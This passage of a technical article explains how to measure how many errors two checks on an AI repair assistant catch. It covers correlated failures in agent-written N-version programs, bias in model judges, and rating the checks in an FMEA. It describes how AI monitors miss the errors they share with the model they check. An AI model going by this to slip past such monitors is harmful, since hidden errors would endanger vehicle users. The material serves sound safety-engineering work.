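Covariance can be negative. If one tenth of the reports are hard for model A and a different tenth are hard for model B, the two models are both wrong on only about 0.6% of reports. B is then wrong on 5.6% of the reports that A gets wrong, a lower rate than if their errors were independent. In theory, diversity can therefore work very well, but only if the models have different weaknesses.

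### Programs written by coding agents

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, which has revived interest in the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with five coding agents, tools that let a language model write, run and correct code. They combined the agents with 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests.

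Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from one mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but the circle whose diameter joins the first two points has a radius of only 5 and also contains the third. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs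 return the wrong result.

For a triangle without an obtuse angle, the two circles are the same, so the mistake often has no effect. A program that fails on about 420 of a million inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. The conditions have yes-or-no answers, so two programs that both get one wrong give the same answer, and comparing them does not reveal the error.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

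Much of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the mean for single programs would have been about 173 failures. The shared mistake remained after voting whenever two of the three programs contained it. Groups that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting therefore removed unusual errors but not common ones, so adding a third program probably won't fix the enclosing-circle mistake.

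Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks, with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. They first discarded programs that failed basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs passed every test for their problem, and voting among three programs raised this to 90%. They calculated that voting achieved 43% of the gain expected if failures were independent, and only 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Voting among five programs did hardly better than voting among three.

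The failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Ordinary testing often misses these inputs, so a team may most need the extra program to catch failures on them, but this is where it provides the least protection. Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most of them ignored how the values were arranged on a grid.

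Nogueira and colleagues stress that current models don't meet the assumption of independence and that no combination beat the best single model. Ron and colleagues agree that the assumption fails but consider voting useful because it reduces failures on average. Their argument is convincing for a team that would otherwise pick one program without knowing how good it is, but much less so for a team that can identify its best model by testing, since that model may do better alone.

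The lack of independence matters more for detection credit. An analyst can't multiply two error rates of 1% and claim that both models will be wrong only once in 10,000 answers. The joint rate must be measured, and even measurement works only for rates above a certain level. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

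Measuring a comparison's coverage requires known answers, because versions can agree on a wrong one. Knight and Leveson describe two earlier experiments in which the researchers assumed that both versions were correct whenever their outputs agreed, and so might have missed every error the versions shared. A workshop that did the same would count every shared error as a right answer and report 100% coverage.

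### Models as judges

A team can also show the second model the assistant's answer and ask whether it is right, instead of asking the model to solve the problem itself. This is convenient for long answers, which software can't easily compare. But if the second model makes the same mistake as the assistant, it may approve a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues studied a simple form of judging, in which one model's own answers serve as the answer key for the others. The judge marks a wrong answer as right if it made the same error, and marks a right answer as wrong if it erred alone. The difference between the judged and true accuracy of model A is therefore

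$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{A right, judge wrong})$$

Suppose model A is right on 70% of questions and the judge on 80%, and the judge accepts A's answer when it matches its own. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or 9% of all questions. The judge is wrong and A is right on 5%. The judge therefore accepts the 65% of answers that both get right and the 9% on which they make the same mistake, which gives A a score of 74%, 4 points too high. Since the judge accepts 9 of every 30 wrong answers, its coverage (the share of wrong answers it rejects) is 70%, which matches the formula for a comparison.

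In the Helm data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often most strongly when the model came from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they failed to identify correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. If a workshop uses a cheap model to check an expensive one, the cheap model may therefore reject many good answers and still approve the errors that both models make.

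Model judges can look more reliable in research than they would be in operation. Manrique and colleagues had a judge score free-text legal answers, and its ranking of the models agreed closely with that of human experts (a rank correlation above 0.88). However, the judge compared each answer with a reference that a legal expert had written, and no such reference exists for a new fault report. Ranking models correctly also doesn't show that the judge can identify individual wrong answers.

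A model that judges another model's answer could do better than one that answers the question independently, because some errors are easier to notice than to avoid. It could also do worse if a fluent explanation persuades it to accept a wrong answer. The workshop can avoid this risk by having the second model choose a procedure before it sees the assistant's answer. The software then compares the two procedure numbers.

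### Choosing a second model

Buying the second model from another company makes shared errors only somewhat less likely. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Models that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions that both got wrong.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Comparing the two models' answers would have detected almost none of these shared errors.

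Changing only the prompt has even less effect. Nogueira and colleagues asked models for step-by-step reasoning or for unconventional solutions, and the overlap in failures hardly changed. Combining different models helped much more. The pair with the least correlated failures, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the gain that three programs with independent failures would give, compared with 43% overall.

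It isn't clear whether stronger models differ more from one another. Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers. One study counted tests that programs failed together and the other counted identical wrong answers, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Manrique and colleagues report that the strongest models gave similar answers regardless of which company made them, but their measure also counts right answers, on which accurate models agree anyway.

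Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify differences without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare them. If two responses share many patterns of characters, compressing them together saves space. With $C$ for the compressed length, the distance between responses $x$ and $y$ is

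$$\text{NCD}(x, y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. The distance between them is $(550 - 400)/500 = 0.3$ if they compress to 550 bytes together, and 0.6 if they compress to 700. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes in each response and repeated the calculation, which let them correct for similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often.

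Greater corrected distance between models went with fewer shared errors on all ten other benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Agreement on errors beyond chance was about half as high among the most distant pairs as among the closest, but still above zero. A team could use this method to draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't provide a coverage figure.

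In the same study, Tieman and Markou took the cases in which at least one model in a pair was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. The figure ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs on a set of difficult science questions, so the choice of pair can matter a lot. A comparison can catch at most 53.5% of either model's errors when the figure is 46.5%, but it would catch about 96% or more at 2.1% if the two models were equally accurate. A low figure doesn't guarantee that a comparison will catch most of the better model's errors, because the figure can also be low when the other model is much weaker and makes many errors of its own.

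The surest method is to run each candidate on questions with known answers and count the shared errors. Suppose the workshop tries three models on its 2,000 old fault reports, of which the assistant gets 100 wrong:

| Second model | Its wrong answers | Also wrong for the assistant | Same wrong procedure | Coverage | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | 100 | 60 | 48 | 52% | 2% |
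| Different company | 160 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 6% |
| Small and cheap | 600 | 50 | 10 | 90% | 29% |

The model from the same company is the most accurate of the three but catches the fewest errors. The cheap model has the highest coverage, but it also flags 550 correct answers, which would keep the senior technician busy. The model from a different company is probably the best choice, with 80 errors caught and 120 false alarms. The 80% figure is for all errors, however, so the workshop would still have to measure coverage of the dangerous ones separately.

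## Measuring coverage and setting the rating

On the workshop's old fault reports, the second model from a different company caught 80 of the assistant's 100 errors. An analyst can't enter that result in an FMEA-MSR yet. It mixes harmless errors with dangerous ones, it comes from old reports rather than current ones, and in a sample of 100 it may partly reflect luck. A measurement that can support a rating takes seven steps, whichever check it concerns:

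1. Define the harmful failure mode precisely enough that two mechanics would agree on whether an answer belongs to it.
2. Collect answers from the intended use and find the wrong ones among them.
3. Label the answers without looking at the results of the checks.
4. Fix all thresholds before scoring anything.
5. Count how many errors the checks flagged in time, separately for each failure mode.
6. Compute a lower confidence bound on the coverage.
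7. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the prompt, the documents or the checks.

### Collecting and labelling errors

Natural errors are rare, but planting artificial ones can inflate measured coverage. If the workshop replaced the right procedure number with a random one, the assistant would seem to recommend a wiper repair for a brake fault, which almost any check would catch, whereas its real errors are far more plausible. Planted errors are especially misleading for a self-consistency check. The assistant never produced the planted answer, so nearly all its new samples will disagree with it, and measured coverage will be close to 100% even if most of the assistant's real errors are stable.

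The best label for a fault report is the repair that cured the van. If the workshop doesn't know which repair did, a mechanic should diagnose the fault before seeing the assistant's answer. Even a low rate of labelling mistakes can greatly distort the measured coverage, because correct answers far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose 400 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the checks flag 328 of the wrong answers and 6% of the correct ones. If a mechanic mislabels 1% of the correct answers as wrong, 96 correct answers are counted as errors, and the checks flag about 6 of them. The measured coverage is then 334 out of 496, or 67%, although the true figure is 82%. A second mechanic should therefore review every answer that the first one labels as wrong, and a sample of the others.

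A team should choose a check's thresholds and prompts on one set of answers and measure its coverage on another. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts for the judge in its grounding check on the same 50 errors. If every prompt really catches 80% of errors and the results vary independently, the best prompt will appear to catch about 90%.

Repeating the test takes less work than the first run because the workshop can keep the fault reports and their correct procedures. After a model update, software can compare the new answers with the stored procedure numbers, and mechanics need to check only the unclear cases. The workshop should still add recent reports each time, because otherwise developers will gradually tune the assistant and the checks to the stored reports.

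### How many errors a claim needs

If a check catches all of $n$ errors, its true coverage could still be below 100%. A check with coverage $c$ catches $n$ independent errors in a row with probability $c^n$. To claim coverage of at least $c$ with 95% confidence, the team needs enough errors to make such a run of luck unlikely:

$$c^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln c}$$

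For 90% coverage this gives 29 errors, since a check with exactly 90% coverage would catch 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time. For 99% it gives 299. Each miss raises the requirement:

| Coverage to claim | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These counts include only wrong answers, and the workshop has to label many more answers to find them. If the assistant is wrong 4% of the time, finding 299 errors requires labeling about 7,500 answers. At 0.1%, it requires labeling about 300,000. High coverage is therefore harder to demonstrate for a more accurate model, even though that model makes the workshop safer.

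When a check catches $k$ of $n$ errors, the lower bound is the coverage $c$ at which catching $k$ or more would have a probability of just 5%:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} c^j (1-c)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

Statistical software solves this directly. For large samples with a fair number of misses, a simpler formula comes close, where $\hat{c} = k/n$ is the measured coverage:

$$c_{\text{lower}} \approx \hat{c} - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{c}(1-\hat{c})}{n}}$$

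Both formulas assume that the errors are independent. Forty reports of a sinking pedal on the same model of van may be one error that the assistant repeats forty times, and the checks will probably catch all of them or none. If 400 errors came in 100 groups of four that always shared the same result, the sample would contain only as much information as 100 independent errors. With a measured coverage of 82%, the lower bound would fall from about 79% to roughly 75%. The workshop should group similar reports before it computes the bound.

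### Combining two unlike checks

The workshop and its sister branches now collect 10,000 of the assistant's answers. Mechanics find that 400 are wrong, and for simplicity we assume all 400 are dangerous. The self-consistency check flags 280 of them and the grounding check flags 300, so their coverages are 70% and 75%. The software withholds an answer if either check flags it.

The two checks work so differently that an analyst might treat their misses as independent. Self-consistency misses 30% of the errors and grounding misses 25%, so under that assumption both would miss $0.30 \times 0.25 = 7.5\%$ of the errors, or 30 answers. Combined coverage would be 92.5%, which is "medium" in DGUV's classes.

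The labelled answers show a different result. The numbers in brackets are those that independence predicts:

| | Grounding flags the error | Grounding misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency flags the error | 252 (210) | 28 (70) | 280 |
| Self-consistency misses it | 48 (90) | 72 (30) | 120 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Of the 400 errors, 72 get past both checks, more than twice the predicted number. The checks catch the other 328, so coverage is 82%, with a lower bound of about 79%. The class drops from "medium" to "low". In DGUV's simplified calculation, the analyst must now assume that 40% rather than 10% of the dangerous answers get through.

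Grounding misses 25% of all errors, but 60% of the errors that self-consistency misses. Vague fault reports, such as the pedal that "goes soft at traffic lights", could explain this overlap, because they can mislead both the assistant and the grounding judge.

An analyst can't work out the combined coverage from the two separate coverages alone. The share of errors that both checks miss could be anywhere from 0%, if they never miss the same error, to 25%, if self-consistency misses everything that grounding misses. Without a joint count, the analyst can safely claim only the 75% coverage of grounding, the better check.

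The total also hides differences between failure modes:

| Failure mode | Errors | Caught | Coverage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved procedure for a different fault | 260 | 200 | 77% | 72% |
| Right repair, but for another model of van | 100 | 88 | 88% | 81% |
| Procedure number that doesn't exist | 40 | 40 | 100% | 93% |

The wrong brake procedure belongs in the first row, so its worksheet entry should use 72%, not the 79% for all errors together.

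The checks reduce the share of answers that are wrong and unflagged from 4% to 0.72%. But they also flag 576 of the 9,600 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 6%. Only 328 of the 904 alarms, or 36%, are real. If the assistant improved and gave 100 wrong answers instead of 400, only 12% of the alarms would be real at the same coverage and false alarm rate.

The software could be set to withhold an answer only when both checks flag it. If just 96 correct answers trigger both, 72% of the alarms would flag actual errors, and technicians would probably take them more seriously. But the checks would catch only 252 of the 400 errors. Coverage would be 63%, and its lower bound of about 59% would count as no coverage under DGUV's classes.

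The workshop could also reduce labelling by having mechanics examine all 904 flagged answers but only a random 1,000 of the 9,096 unflagged ones. They would find about 8 errors among those 1,000, which suggests about 73 misses in total. That estimate is close to the true 72 but much less certain. The 95% upper bound on misses would be about 131, so the lower bound on coverage would be about 71% instead of 79%.

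### What follows an alarm

The monitoring scale rates detection and response together, so an alarm that triggers no response earns no credit. NC State University lists several responses to a data fault: logging a fault code, restarting the system, switching to a degraded mode, or continuing with a corrected, old or estimated value. Some of these suit the assistant better than others.

A log helps the workshop find patterns later, but the technician still receives the wrong procedure. There is also no previous value to use instead, and an estimated value would be another model output that needs its own check.

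The closest equivalent of a restart is to ask the assistant again and release the new answer if it passes. This takes little effort, but the new answer may also be wrong and pass the checks. Suppose half of the 328 withheld errors lead to another wrong answer, and the checks again miss 18% of those. About 30 more dangerous answers then reach technicians, and the share of errors the system stops falls from 82% to less than 75%. Asking again until an answer passes would lower that share further.

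The best choice for the workshop is a degraded mode in which a senior technician takes over the report. The repair takes longer, but the van doesn't leave with the wrong one. This also depends on a person. If the senior technician gets used to false alarms and approves one in ten of the withheld errors, the system stops only 295 of the 400, or 74%. In general,

$$\text{effective coverage} = \text{coverage} \times P(\text{safe response} \mid \text{flagged})$$

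The workshop can improve the second factor by hiding the assistant's answer until the senior technician has made a diagnosis. It must also plan for the workload, which is about 150 hours for 904 alarms at ten minutes each. Nearly two thirds of that time is spent on answers that were right.

### Random faults and systematic errors

All these calculations treat the share of errors caught as a probability. Some safety assessors reject this for learned components and grant no numerical credit. Others accept statistical evidence as long as the domain of use stays fixed.

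The sceptics can point to the structure of the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of Part 2, has an annex for calculating the diagnostic coverage of a hardware element. The draft covers systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or operation, in separate tables of techniques. Hardware parts fail at random times but at fairly steady rates, whereas the assistant repeats the same error whenever a matching report arrives.

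A coverage figure for such errors therefore depends on which reports arrive. If the workshop starts servicing electric vans before it has their manuals, the grounding check will have little text with which to contradict a wrong answer. Even with the same checks and the same assistant, combined coverage on those vans could fall from 82% to about 70%, the level self-consistency achieves alone, or lower if the assistant's mistakes there are more stable.

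The other side replies that the errors may be deterministic, but the reports still arrive by chance. Because nobody knows which van will come in next, the probability that the next dangerous answer triggers an alarm is meaningful, and the workshop can estimate it from a sample. Under the IEC draft, experience also counts to some extent as evidence about systematic failures, since the draft includes requirements for "proven in use" elements. The statistical argument holds only while the mix of reports, the model and the documents stay much the same.

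The second position is more convincing for an FMEA. FMEA ratings help a team decide what to work on first, and a measured 72% is better evidence for that decision than an assumed 0% or a supplier's promise. The sceptics' objection is stronger against putting the figure into a hardware formula. Multiplying a relay's failure rate by one minus its coverage assumes random failures at known rates, and a percentage from fault reports doesn't justify that assumption for the assistant. An analyst can use the figure in the worksheet, with its date and domain of use, and keep it out of any claimed safety integrity level (SIL), the standard's grade for how dependable a safety function must be.

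### What the standards say about AI and monitors

The new edition of IEC 61508 addresses AI by dividing software into three technology classes. Roughly, existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no agreed set of sufficient methods. According to BSI's page on the draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft doesn't cover class III software, although the concept of a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

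A large language model probably belongs to class III, because engineers have no accepted way to show in advance how it will behave on every input. If so, IEC 61508 offers no direct route to a safety claim for the assistant. The code that looks up a procedure number in the register is ordinary software and easier to assess.

Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 entry for Part 1. Part 2 adds requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, according to IEC's entry for that part. Both matter to anyone who uses one learned component to monitor another. Under the draft of Part 1, a person can form part of a safety-related system, but the draft doesn't cover the human factors in detail. The workshop therefore has to find its own evidence about how reliably the senior technician responds.

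*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control. It also covers using AI to design safety functions. A conventional monitor resembles the simple controllers that can override a learned planner. The register lookup fits this arrangement, but the grounding check fits only partly, because its judge is a language model. An analyst should list that judge in the FMEA as a learned component with its own failure modes.

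Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, keeps the same distinction. The scope of the guidance part includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The part with worked applications was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers undesired behaviour caused by insufficient outputs of AI elements, as well as by systematic errors and random hardware errors. The separate category for insufficient outputs is useful in this dispute because a wrong output from a correctly built model doesn't fit well into either of the two older categories. The specification concerns AI that affects vehicles in series production, so it suits the car's detector much better than the workshop's assistant.

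### From coverage to a monitoring rating

The analyst now has to convert 72% into a rating from 1 to 10. VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment AIAG and VDA* (2018), another version of the draft handbook's presentation, describes the monitoring ratings in words, without percentages. AIAG's (2020) corrections to the published handbook refer analysts to an annex of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 to determine how effective a diagnostic monitor is.

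For the assistant, an analyst could use DGUV's class limits as a working convention:

| Lower bound on effective coverage | Closest wording in the draft scale | Monitoring rating |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence, or the response comes too late | No detection in time | 10 |
| Below 60% | Detection almost never, or in very few conditions | 8–9 |
| 60% to below 90% | Low probability of detection or response | 7 |
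| 90% to below 99% | Detection in many, very many or most conditions | 4–6 |
| 99% or more | Automatic detection and response with high probability | 3 |

Ratings 2 and 1 require the system to always detect the failure, which no sample of errors can prove. These ratings need a stronger argument, such as a machine-checked proof or a rule that every error of that type must violate.

The wrong brake procedure gets a rating of 7. If the senior technician wrongly approves one in ten of the withheld errors, the bound falls from 72% to about 65%, but the rating stays the same. The system catches about three quarters of the errors, but a 7 is reasonable because 60 of the 260 still reached a technician without a warning.

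The rating also depends on whether the alarm comes in time. If monitoring and response take longer than the fault tolerant time interval, the rating is 10, whatever share of errors the check eventually catches. The workshop should therefore withhold each answer until both checks have finished. If it showed the answer at once and sent a warning ten minutes later, the technician might already have started the wrong repair, and any warning that came after the van had left would count as a miss.

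Other scales can give a very different rating. In Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018), rank 5 covers failures that online periodic monitoring may detect, and rank 4 covers those it will most likely detect. An analyst could reasonably give the assistant's checks a 4 on this scale and a 7 on the other. The worksheet should therefore record the measured coverage, the bound and the name of the scale next to the rating.

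### Why better detection may not lower the priority

In the older FMEA method, teams multiplied the severity, occurrence and detection ratings to get a risk priority number. With a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 7, improving detection from 10 to 4 lowers this number from 700 to 280, so the risk seems to have fallen by 60%. Omnex quotes the 2008 FMEA manual's warning against using a risk priority number threshold to decide whether to act.

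The 2019 handbook replaced the product with a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low action priority. For a severity of 9 or 10, the design FMEA table reproduced by Omnex reads:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
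| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

At an occurrence of 6 or more, the priority is high whatever the detection rating. According to VDA QMC's presentation, these cases are effects on safety or regulatory compliance with a high or very high occurrence rating. Detection makes the most difference at an occurrence of 2 or 3, where a better rating can lower the priority from high to low.

The assistant's brake error has a severity of 10. Experience might bring its occurrence rating down from near 10, but probably not below 6. An older scale reproduced by the University of Idaho gives a rating of 7 to one failure in 25 events, which is the assistant's 4% error rate. The scales aren't interchangeable, but both place the assistant in the top row of the table.

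The design table concerns tests before release, so the credit for a check in operation belongs in the FMEA-MSR, where the result is similar. In the draft's extract for a severity of 10, the priority is high for every frequency from 3 upwards if the monitoring rating is 4 or worse, so a rating of 7 is not enough to lower it. At a frequency of 5 or more, even ratings of 1 and 2 leave the priority high. According to the draft, the product then meets its safety requirements but not its reliability requirements, because good monitoring leads to frequent warnings and unscheduled workshop visits. Likewise, the assistant would often withhold answers from technicians.

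An analyst can't instead lower the severity rating for the whole row to that of a delay. Withholding an answer turns a brake failure into a delay only when the error triggers an alarm, and the other 60 errors in the first failure mode still have a severity of 10.

The workshop can still use the assistant if the priority is high. Omnex says the team must either identify a suitable action to improve its controls or document why the current ones are adequate, and that the rating expresses the need for action rather than the size of the risk. It also recommends that management review the most severe effects. The measured coverage is useful evidence for that review because the checks cut silent dangerous answers from 400 to 72 in every 10,000.

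To lower the priority itself, the workshop has to make the error less frequent. It could improve the assistant on brake faults or send all brake reports to a senior technician instead. The second option would remove most of the danger at once, but it depends on recognising brake reports reliably, so the software that sorts them needs its own row in the worksheet.

### When there are no labelled failures

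If the workshop has no examples of a new assistant's errors before the assistant goes into use, the worksheet should show that lack of evidence. VDA QMC's frequency scale gives a 10 when the frequency is unknown, and Omnex's table gives a detection rating of 10 when nobody has developed a test procedure. An unmeasured check should likewise get a monitoring rating of 10, even if a similar check performed well elsewhere.

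A model of the monitor can help the team plan. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties over Stochastic Detectors* notes that early estimates of a monitor's quality rely either on complex models that may be inaccurate in unknown ways or on data that will exist only after the system is built. It proposes modelling each detector as a random process and combining the detectors' error rates to estimate the monitor's. The workshop could use such a model to compare designs, but the overlap between the two checks on the assistant shows how wrong an estimate can be when dependent checks are treated as independent.

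Exact rules are an exception. The workshop doesn't need 299 natural errors to know that a register lookup rejects procedure numbers that aren't in the register. It can verify the code, test it with made-up numbers and confirm that the software withholds the answer. Artificial errors work here because every error of this type breaks the same rule, but the result applies only to this type of error.

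To get evidence for the other rows, the workshop can first run the assistant without showing its answers to technicians. They diagnose and repair the vans as before, and the software later compares the assistant's answers with the repairs that worked. With 40 reports a day and an error rate of 4%, the workshop would collect 29 errors in about 18 working days. If the checks caught all 29, it could claim 90% coverage for all those errors combined. Claiming 99% would take at least 187 working days, and a separate claim for one failure mode would take longer still. Until the workshop has enough errors for a failure mode, that row's rating should stay at 10.
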